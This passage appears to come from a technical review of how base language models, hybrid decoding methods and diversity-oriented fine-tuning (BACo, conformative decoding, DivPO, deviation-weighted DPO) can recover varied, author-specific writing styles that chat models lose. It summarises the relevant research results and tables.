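Another way to avoid a chat model's house style is to use a base model, which hasn't been trained as an assistant and so should have no assistant style to revert to. It also doesn't reliably follow requests, so the user has to write the beginning of a document that the target author could have written and let the model continue it.

### Writing a document instead of a request

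Suppose someone wants a new piece in the style of a little-known newspaper columnist. With a chat model, they would paste in three old columns and ask for a fourth about parking fines. With a base model, they would write a mock page from an archive of the columnist's work. The page would contain the columnist's name, the three columns with their headlines and dates, and then a fourth headline, "The trouble with parking fines", perhaps followed by an opening sentence. The model should then continue the page with a fourth column in the columnist's style.

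| Step | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Set the subject | State it in an instruction | Put it in the headline or first sentence |
| Show the style | Paste samples into the user's message | Make the samples earlier parts of the same document |
| Generate | The assistant replies | The model continues the document |
| Stop | The model ends its reply | The user cuts the text, for example at the next headline |
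| Correct a fault | Ask for a revision | Edit or discard the continuation, then generate again |

A continuation prompt and a chat prompt can differ by only a few words. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven et al., 2025) tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on story premises from Reddit. The continuation prompt gave the premise, the words "The story is as follows:" and the first 20 tokens of a human story. The chat prompt replaced the quoted words with "Write a story" and added each model's chat markers. On almost every measure, the tuned models wrote more varied stories from the continuation prompt than from the chat prompt, so users can get some of the benefit of a base model without using one.

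The first continuation is often poor, so users generate several and choose. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) built a writing interface for GPT-3 around this idea, treating the model as a generator of many possible texts. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* describes Loom, a similar tool by janus that lets the user set the number and length of continuations and then sift through them. A commenter on *Creative writing with LLMs, part 2* also prefers text completion, generating a couple of hundred tokens at a time and editing along the way. When the commenter discusses the plot with a model first, the model tends to take up one idea and go into "default mode" for the rest.

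Choosing among continuations at every step is much more efficient than judging whole drafts. Suppose 30% of 200-token continuations are good enough to keep, regardless of the preceding text. A 2,000-token column needs ten good continuations in a row, which would happen in about six in a million drafts written without selection. With 16 continuations to choose from at each step, the chance of finding a good one every time is about 97%. But the model then generates 32,000 tokens to produce 2,000, and somebody has to read many of them.

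### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four instruction-tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models spread their answers much more evenly, although 7 was still the most common.

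Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals more even, and at 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned models were closer to uniform than the base model. But the tuned models' sequences most often contained no repeated number, which would happen by chance only about once in 650 sequences. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as random sequences do.

West and Potts also had the models play two games in which predictable players lose. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the opponent searched one place. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

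| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Imitating a writer requires following a pattern as well as being unpredictable, so the games are weak evidence about style. The poetry test is more relevant, although its prompts contained no samples to imitate. The models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each subject, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five from the 70-billion-parameter base model and five from each of two tuned versions. In separate comparisons, they judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

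The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four subjects, but it wrote the most preferred poem on only one and the most pleasant on none. If every poem had been equally likely to win, the chance of any one of the three models winning all four originality contests would have been about 1 in 27. The contests were small, with about eight comparisons per poem, and the results depended only on each model's best poem. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of only 10.5 out of 15.

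Preference correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Preference training on judgements like these would therefore favour pleasant poems over original ones. Original poems could still use familiar forms. The base model's published coffee poem is about adenosine and receptors, but it rhymes "insane" with "brain".

### Continuing 500 words of human prose

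*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares models' continuations of human texts with the real ones. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a collection of contemporary British English in many genres. The base models received only these words. Tuned models tended to summarise the text, rate it or answer questions in it instead of continuing it, so the researchers also instructed them to continue in the same manner and style.

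They scored the texts on six dimensions of *register*, how language varies with situation and purpose. Each dimension combines features of grammar and vocabulary that tend to occur together. For example, second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and short words all raise a text's score for involvement.

| Dimension | From | To | Common shift in the models' texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Towards informational |
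| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Little |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation | Explicit reference | Strongly towards explicit |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral exposition | No general direction reported |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Towards non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated as the speaker goes along | Integrated | Little |

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best overall score. On average, its text differed from the human continuations about as much as the second parts of the human texts differed from the first. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did very well, especially on dimension 3, where most other models failed, but it shifted significantly on dimensions 1, 2 and 4.

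The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts. Regardless of the original text, these continuations clustered at about −30 on dimension 1, which is extremely informational, and 7.5 on dimension 4, which is towards open persuasion. In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo's fiction differed in register between chat mode and completion mode, but its press and academic writing were roughly the same in both. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI had also used RLHF on the version with a completion mode.

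The overall score has a serious weakness because it averages the signed differences between each continuation and the human one, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that gave every text the average register of the whole collection would get a perfect score. The plots of individual texts are better evidence, and davinci-002's showed no conspicuous outliers or strong genre effects.

The models also received different prompts, so some of the tuned models' failures may come from the prompt. The tuned models were told to write at least 5,000 words, and in the earlier test on *New Yorker* stories, an instruction alone made a base model's continuations much less varied.

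### Sounding like people in conversation

In a third comparison, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave seven base models and their post-trained versions real conversations and had each model write one participant's next message. On Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot conversations, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text overlap, where 1 means they are indistinguishable. The post-trained models scored substantially lower.

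They also compared how well each model predicted human messages and its own. A model that has learned the distribution of human messages should predict both about equally well. The base models came close to this, but the tuned models predicted their own messages much better than human ones.

In a travel-planning task, the person had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating. When the assistant greeted them and asked how they were, the human and the base model both said they were fine, but the tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Across the task, tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people.

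This result suggests that base models can recover ordinary human reticence, which is part of how a person writes. But MAUVE compares whole collections of messages, so a high score doesn't show that each message suited its speaker. The models may also have seen some of these public conversations in training.

### What goes wrong

Base models often fail at tasks that chat models do easily. The base models that Peeperkorn and colleagues tested often repeated themselves or wrote something other than a story when their prompts lacked a human-written opening. Kang and colleagues found that base models sometimes drifted off topic in conversations and could lose track of a speaker's intentions in long ones.

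The problem is worse in smaller languages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* reran its test in Czech, and most base models repeated fragments or reverted to English. The paper concluded that no truly functional base model existed for Czech.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the diversity and quality of answers to open-ended requests from real users. Out of ten answers, the Llama 3 8B base model gave an average of 8.13 with different meanings, compared with 2.58 for the instruction-tuned version. But a reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the tuned model's 7.62. Requests put a base model at a disadvantage, and reward models may give higher scores to the tuned model's style. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and some of the base model's extra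 meanings were probably bad answers.

Base models can also produce more varied text than the writer they are supposed to imitate, as Olmo 3's base model did when it continued stories. Too much variety is as much an error in imitation as too little. Someone can reduce the variety by keeping only the best continuations, but the result then depends partly on how well that person recognizes the style.

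### Combining a base model with a tuned one

Several methods combine a base model's variety with a tuned model's reliability. In the simplest, Kang and colleagues' *tandem model*, the base model writes several candidate messages and a tuned model picks one without rewriting it. This automates the selection that a Loom user does by hand.

The tuned model apparently didn't often pick whatever sounded most like an assistant, which was an obvious risk, since the tandem's MAUVE scores were nearly the same as the base models'. The tandem also came closer to people in how it ordered conversational moves, such as requesting something and then giving details. For sequences of three moves, its divergence from human conversation was 0.280, compared with 0.325 to 0.331 for three larger base models and 0.321 to 0.389 for their tuned versions. But selecting one message at a time is easier than keeping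 up a writer's style over several pages.

#### Switching between words

Wang, Yang and colleagues' method, *BACo*, switches between the base and tuned models within a single answer. The best version uses the tuned model when that model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, it uses the base model if the base model's top probability is below a threshold, which suggests that many continuations are plausible, and the tuned model if not. Raising the threshold means the base model generates more of the text.

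The researchers measured *coverage*, the area under the curve of diversity against quality as a method's settings change. A high score means the method offers good combinations of the two. The table shows average coverage on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests.

| Method | Coverage, all measures | Coverage, measures of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Tuned model alone | 0.200 | 0.128 |
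| Switching between two tuned models | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Switching at random between base and tuned | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| Best switching rule | 0.474 | 0.452 |

The researchers report a 21.3% joint gain in diversity and quality over the strongest earlier training-free methods. By this measure, most of the benefit came from including a base model, although the researchers emphasise the value of well-designed rules. Random switching scored nearly as well as the best rule, and higher on measures of meaning than two of the simpler rules.

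Four expert annotators also preferred BACo. On NoveltyBench, they rated its quality 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model, and found its answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons. On users' chat requests, the quality ratings were closer, at 3.83 and 3.44. It is surprising that mixing in a weaker model improved quality so much, especially since the reward model scored the two methods almost equally on NoveltyBench. The annotators may have disliked habits in the tuned model's writing that the reward model does not penalise.

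BACo still leaves much of the repetition in place. When the researchers applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, 15% of answer pairs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. The base model also contributed less as an answer went on, which helps vary a story's premise but may leave the later prose in the tuned model's style. At high thresholds, answers sometimes ended too early.

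#### Blending the probabilities

*Conformative decoding*, from Peeperkorn and colleagues, combines the two models' probabilities for every token. It first applies top-p to the tuned model, then samples from the surviving tokens with probability

p(x) ∝ p_tuned(x)^γ × p_base(x)^(1−γ).

Suppose the tuned model gives a rhyming word a probability of 90%, an unrhymed word 9% and everything else 1%, while the base model gives the first two 30% each. With top-p at 0.95, only those two words survive. At γ = 0.5, the unrhymed word's probability rises from 9% to 24%. The method helps least when the tuned model is most certain. If the tuned model had given the rhyming word 96%, top-p would have removed every alternative and the base model would have had no influence.

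In the story experiment, with these settings, conformative decoding made the stories for each premise significantly more varied for four of the five models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose wording became less varied. Peeperkorn and colleagues describe the improvements as "significant but modest". A precision score, which measures how many of the stories resemble human ones, stayed level or rose slightly.

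None of these hybrids has been tested by supplying samples from an unfamiliar writer and measuring how close the output comes to that writer's new work, which is the most important test here. They also require running two models, and blending probabilities requires access to both models' scores.

### Which base models are available?

Several very large base models are available to download in late 2026, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion. At about one byte per parameter, V4-Pro-Base needs roughly 1.6 terabytes of memory for its weights alone, far more than an ordinary computer has. Smaller options include the Olmo 3 base models, whose training data is public.

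The American company Arcee AI released two base versions of Trinity Large, its model with roughly 400 billion parameters. Trinity-Large-Base went through the full pretraining run of 17 trillion tokens, while TrueBase is a copy from the same run after 10 trillion tokens. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the company released TrueBase to offer a model trained without instruction data, since most models that developers call "base" have some in their training. Developers typically add such data in the later phases of pretraining, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*.

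TrueBase was trained without instruction data, but people probably didn't write all of its training text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text made for pretraining. About 6.5 trillion were web documents that models had rephrased, sometimes as questions and answers or in a more instructional tone. If all 8 trillion went into the 20-trillion-token collection from which the developers drew the training text, they made up about 40% of it. The report describes the same mixture in every phase, with more mathematics and code later on, so TrueBase probably learned from a great deal of this synthetic text.

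DeepSeek took some precautions against machine-written text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the developers filtered mass-produced and templated web pages out of a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, though such a filter could easily miss a single fluent article by a chatbot. In a middle phase of training, the developers also added agentic data, which generally means records of models using tools to carry out tasks. If the published base models come from after that phase, they have already learned from some assistant-like behaviour.

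Other developers disclose less. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, which lists how much synthetic text went into well-known open models, marks the figure for xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed.

### Does a base model show the style before tuning?

A recent base model shows how a model writes before its own post-training, but its pretraining data may already include text written by other, post-trained models. When a base model rhymes much less than its tuned version, post-training still accounts for the difference. But if the base model has already picked up some chatbot habits, the difference understates how far the tuned version is from a model trained only on human writing.

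A habit that both versions share is harder to interpret, because a base model that writes "delve into" or compares time to a river might have learned this from people, chatbots, or both. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that corresponds to the assistant persona. Pushing the base versions in that direction tended to make them write from the perspective of a helpful person. The paper concludes that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters the base model had already learned. That is plausible, but both base models date from 2024, so their pretraining text may already have included helpful prose by chatbots.

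Older text avoids this problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares davinci-002 to fallout-free steel made before the first nuclear tests, in the belief that its training predates the use of other models' output. AI Beat describes a stricter case, Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It cannot have learned any habit from a chatbot during pretraining, but it would not have learned how a modern blogger writes either.

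Trinity Large offers a useful comparison for modern prose because Arcee AI also released a lightly post-trained version, Preview. Researchers could give TrueBase, Trinity-Large-Base and Preview the same unfinished columns by a little-known writer. If Trinity-Large-Base kept less of the writer's style than TrueBase, that would point to the later part of pretraining, including any instruction data there. A loss of style between Trinity-Large-Base and Preview would point to post-training.

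## What does further training recover?

Training a language model on one author's work is meant to make it write like that author. Changing post-training is meant to keep a model's answers varied, and success at one of these goals doesn't imply success at the other.

### Training on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked skilled writers and language models to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. The 50 authors ranged from Hemingway and Virginia Woolf to Han Kang and Sally Rooney. Nearly all of the 28 human writers had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American programme. Each author was imitated by three of the writers.

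Every prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same prompts and wrote 50 passages each.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors in the study. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They then trained the copy to write each passage from its description, its word count and the author's name. They kept the test passage out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers compared with all three human imitations.

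The judges were 516 college-educated readers recruited online and the 28 writers, who served as experts but never judged their own work. The judges read a human passage and a machine passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. The table gives the odds ratios and the share of comparisons in which judges chose the machine's passage. The shares for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

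| Judges and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: chose AI | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preferences on both style and writing quality. When the models were only prompted, general readers had no clear preference on style but already thought the machine passages were better written.

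The odds ratios make these preferences look stronger than they are. A ratio of 8.16 compares the odds of choosing the machine's passage with the odds of choosing the human one. Because choosing one passage means rejecting the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which were a little under 3 to 1. Likewise, the "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing over that of prompted models was about 2.5 or 2.8 to 1.

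Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for software to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and 0% of the fine-tuned ones.

The researchers asked GPT-4o to fix grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages, and regenerated any that copied the original or left out part of the required content. The human passages didn't get this help. The human writers had unlimited time, but one later described the task as paid work and mentioned "constraints on my time", so their passages may not be their best work.

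### What the judges valued

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that experts preferred human writing to prompted models' writing in 82.7% of quality comparisons. This appears to be the same expert data, since the numbers of writers and passages match, as do the experts' agreement scores. The figure is higher because each comparison now counts once, by majority vote. If three judges independently choose the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

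The study added a panel of 131 general readers. Like the earlier readers, they preferred the fine-tuned model, choosing its passage in 69% of comparisons on quality and 80% on style.

It also examined the judges' reasons. General readers often praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow, while experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and syntax. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although very long sentences are characteristic of his style. If raters with similar tastes judge a chat model's answers, preference training could reward plain prose even when the user asks for Wallace's style.

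Experts were also susceptible to this. In interviews after the study, one writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" when judging quality. The style comparisons are therefore better evidence of successful imitation than the quality comparisons.

### Why prompting had failed

GPT-4o was one of the three models whose prompted imitations experts had disliked, but further training made it competitive with skilled human imitators. Prompting therefore did not fail because of a limit in the underlying model. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on Whitman had already suggested the same for poetry.

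Unlike the studies of bloggers and reviewers, the experiment also compares a chat model with skilled people working from the same samples. Experts judged the human imitations closer to the author's style about 71% of the time, so the 20 excerpts probably contained enough information for a better imitation than the prompted models produced. This isn't certain, because the writers chose which authors to imitate and may have known those authors' books well, but the models had probably seen many of the same books in pretraining.

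It is less clear why fine-tuning worked. The training data contained, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompts, so the models may have learned details of each author's style that 20 excerpts could not show. Fine-tuning may also have removed GPT-4o's default style, allowing the model to use what it had already learned about the author.

Two results favour the second explanation. First, the amount of text in an author's books had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the fine-tuned model. Second, fine-tuning removed nearly all signs of machine writing. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between a passage's detector score and the experts' choices for prompted models, but 1.3% after fine-tuning, indistinguishable from zero.

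A more direct test would be to fine-tune GPT-4o on many authors, then give it 20 excerpts by an author left out of that training. If it imitated the new author well, that would mean fine-tuning helps mainly by removing the house style. If it did not, training on the particular author would matter more.

### How much text is enough?

When Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled all the readers, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the comparisons on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised the rate at which readers chose the machine's text by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality, but the gains varied widely, and a few authors' models did worse after fine-tuning.

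Tony Tulathimutte had published only two books, while the researchers had 22 by Haruki Murakami. Corpus size was unrelated to success, which suggests that two books can be enough. This doesn't show that ten emails or blog posts would be enough, because even the smallest collection contained far more text than most people could supply.

The method is cheap for an author with published books. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, while the MFA writers would have earned about $25,000 for the same length. That comparison leaves out the work of turning short passages into a coherent book, which the experiment did not attempt. Access was also limited, because GPT-4o was the only one of the three models that users could fine-tune through the developer's service at the time.

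### The copyright dispute

American copyright law protects an author's expression but not style itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues nevertheless argue that training a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as *fair use*, the legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Their main reason is that the imitations could compete with the author's own books.

The US Copyright Office has raised a similar concern, that cheap machine-written books could dilute the market for human ones. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training on books, the judge accepted this theory in principle but ruled for Meta. The judge also thought machine-written books would do little to replace those of well-known authors, because readers look for books by those authors in particular.

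Chakrabarty and colleagues dispute this, but their experiment provides only indirect evidence. Readers chose between a machine's passage and a human imitator's, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. The researchers left out the author's real passages because readers might recognise them or find them online. The results therefore show that fine-tuned models can compete with human imitators, but not that readers would buy an imitation instead of a new book by the author.

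### Does fine-tuning make a model repetitive?

Chakrabarty and colleagues collected only one passage from each fine-tuned model, so their experiment can't detect repetition.

The experiments by Skobelev and colleagues on surveys and programming problems provide some evidence on variety. Their *collision ratio* divides the chance that two answers from the model match by the same chance for two people. If a fraction p(a) of people give answer a to a question, and the model gives it with probability q(a), the ratio is

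R = Σₐ q(a)² / Σₐ p(a)².

A ratio of 1 means equal variety, above 1 means the model is too narrow, and below 1 means it is too varied.

Fine-tuning can leave a model's answers too concentrated or too spread out. Suppose people choose equally between two answers. If a model is trained on only a few responses, one answer may happen to appear more often, and the model may learn probabilities of 80% and 20%. Its ratio is then 0.68/0.50, or 1.36. Another model may start with its probability spread too widely, giving 40% to each of the two common answers and dividing the other 20% among hundreds of rare ones. Its ratio is about 0.64.

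On surveys, all four models stayed within 10% of human variety once they had more than about 3,000 training examples. Training on very few examples could move a model further from human variety. Qwen3.5 2B started close to human variety, but on one American survey the ratio of its variety to that of humans rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

On programming problems, the two Qwen models were too varied before fine-tuning and the two Gemma models too narrow, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1. Some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from errors, because the human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

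A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee the right answers. If 80% of people say yes and 20% say no, a model that reverses those percentages still scores 1.

An author's books are harder to learn from than a survey because they contain only one version of each passage. To learn the author's range, the model has to generalise from many passages on different subjects.

### Choosing less typical winners

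Another approach changes preference training so that it doesn't always favour the most typical good answer. Soft Preference Learning does this by giving variety its own weight in the objective. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual DPO objective but changes which answers it compares.

When a reward model selects the pairs for DPO, it often takes the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO) works as follows:

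1. The model writes many answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another.
3. The least typical answer in the top group becomes the chosen one, and the most typical answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
4. The model trains on this pair with the ordinary DPO objective.

Suppose a model's poems score between 2 and 10, and each group covers a quarter of that range. Any poem scoring at least 8 can then be chosen. If two rhymed quatrains score 10 and 9 and a free-verse poem scores 8, DPO would choose the quatrain that scored 10, while DivPO would probably choose the free verse. Widening the groups increases variety but allows weaker poems to be chosen.

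The method needs a way to decide which answers are typical. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the model's own probability for an answer, how often the answer's words appear in the other answers, and another language model's judgement.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B invented people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. The original chat model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The table gives the number of different values as a percentage of the correctly formatted answers from 10,000 attempts. The DPO and DivPO models here kept generating new answers for comparison during training.

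| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| DivPO | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 54.1% |

The paper describes DivPO's personas as 45.6% more diverse than DPO's, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. DivPO's average diversity was more than six times as high as DPO's, and its quality score was slightly better.

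The results for fiction are less impressive. The paper also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, but that figure comes from a task in which the models only listed five keywords for each story title. Quality fell by 6.4%. The researchers then had the original Llama write one-paragraph stories from each model's keywords:

| Source of the keywords | Different words in the stories | Quality score |
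|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, narrow groups (10%) | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, wider groups (30%) | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, widest groups (50%) | 921 | 0.1528 |

With the 30% setting, stories written from DivPO's keywords had only 15% more distinct words than stories written from DPO's. The original Llama wrote all the stories, so this experiment can't show whether DivPO changes a model's prose.

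### Giving unusual answers more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the pairs but give some more influence. For every answer, they calculate its *deviation*, the average distance between its embedding and those of all other answers to the same prompt. If δ is the adjusted deviation of the winning answer and L the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, the new loss is

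L_new = δ × L.

They subtract the lowest deviation from each one, then rescale the results to add up to the number of answers. If four stories have deviations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, for example, their weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the most unusual story wins, and nothing from pairs in which the most typical one wins.

The training data came from a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Chung and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these stories with SFT, then applied either ordinary or weighted DPO. They could calculate deviation from embeddings of meaning, style or both.

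Weighting by meaning or by style increased variety in that respect. Using both increased both kinds of variety, usually with little loss of quality. The best Llama model was nearly as varied as the human writers, and its quality score was slightly below that of GPT-4o prompted to make each story different from the last.

The quality score has a bias, however. It came from a reward model trained on the votes from the same forum, so it may favour models that learned to write like that forum's users. Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them:

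| Comparison | Weighted model more varied | Other model more varied | Weighted model had the best story | Other model had the best story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 68% | 24% |
| With ordinary DPO | 62% | 26% | 50% | 34% |

The remaining judgements were undecided. The difference in quality between the weighted model and ordinary DPO was too small to rule out chance. The judges read summaries rather than the stories, so their ratings reflect variety in plot but not in style.

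The weighting wasn't responsible for all the variety, since even the models trained on the Reddit stories with ordinary DPO were more varied than the existing chat models. Chung and colleagues suggest this was because the data contained many people's answers to the same prompt, which fits the findings of Skobelev and colleagues.

Collecting that many answers is expensive, so the experiments also included smaller sets. With at most four stories per prompt, weighted training reduced quality, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or using only highly rated winners fixed this. Both fixes removed some of the added variety, but the model's stories were still more varied than with DPO or DivPO.

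### What these methods may miss

Measures based on words or embeddings can miss repetition in how a story unfolds. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* tested for this repetition in stories' emotional arcs and in how they open. Diversity in both still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve it.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that rewards a set of answers for both quality and differences in meaning. It uses determinantal point processes, which favour sets of dissimilar items. The method could still miss repeated story structures if its measure of meaning doesn't capture them.

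DivPO and deviation weighting encourage a model to give different answers to the same prompt, which is a different problem from imitating a writer. Neither paper tested whether the model followed a writer's samples more closely.

### Keeping the ability to follow instructions

Training on creative writing can make a chat model worse at following requests. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) avoids starting from a chat model at all. It continues pretraining a base model on creative writing, then restores the ability to follow instructions by adding back the difference between the original chat and base models' weights:

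new weights = creative base model + s × (chat model − original base model).

The setting s controls how much of the difference made by the chat model's training is added, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. A high value might also bring back more of the house style, since that difference contains everything the model learned in post-training. Spectrum Tuning had a similar trade-off, improving steerability but leading to more failures to follow precise instructions.

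*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches one model to insert special markers that start more creative, base-model-like spans within an answer. Human judges rated its stories more creative than an ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of comparisons, and the researchers report no loss of quality. After the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model also scored about five points higher on one benchmark than an ordinary chat model.

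It is unclear whether large laboratories use any of these methods in their chat models. Researchers at Meta helped develop DivPO, and most of the researchers who developed deviation weighting worked at Midjourney, known for its image generator. Neither paper reports using its method in a released model. Song's *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists both among the research methods for countering mode collapse, alongside Verbalized Sampling and Spectrum Tuning.
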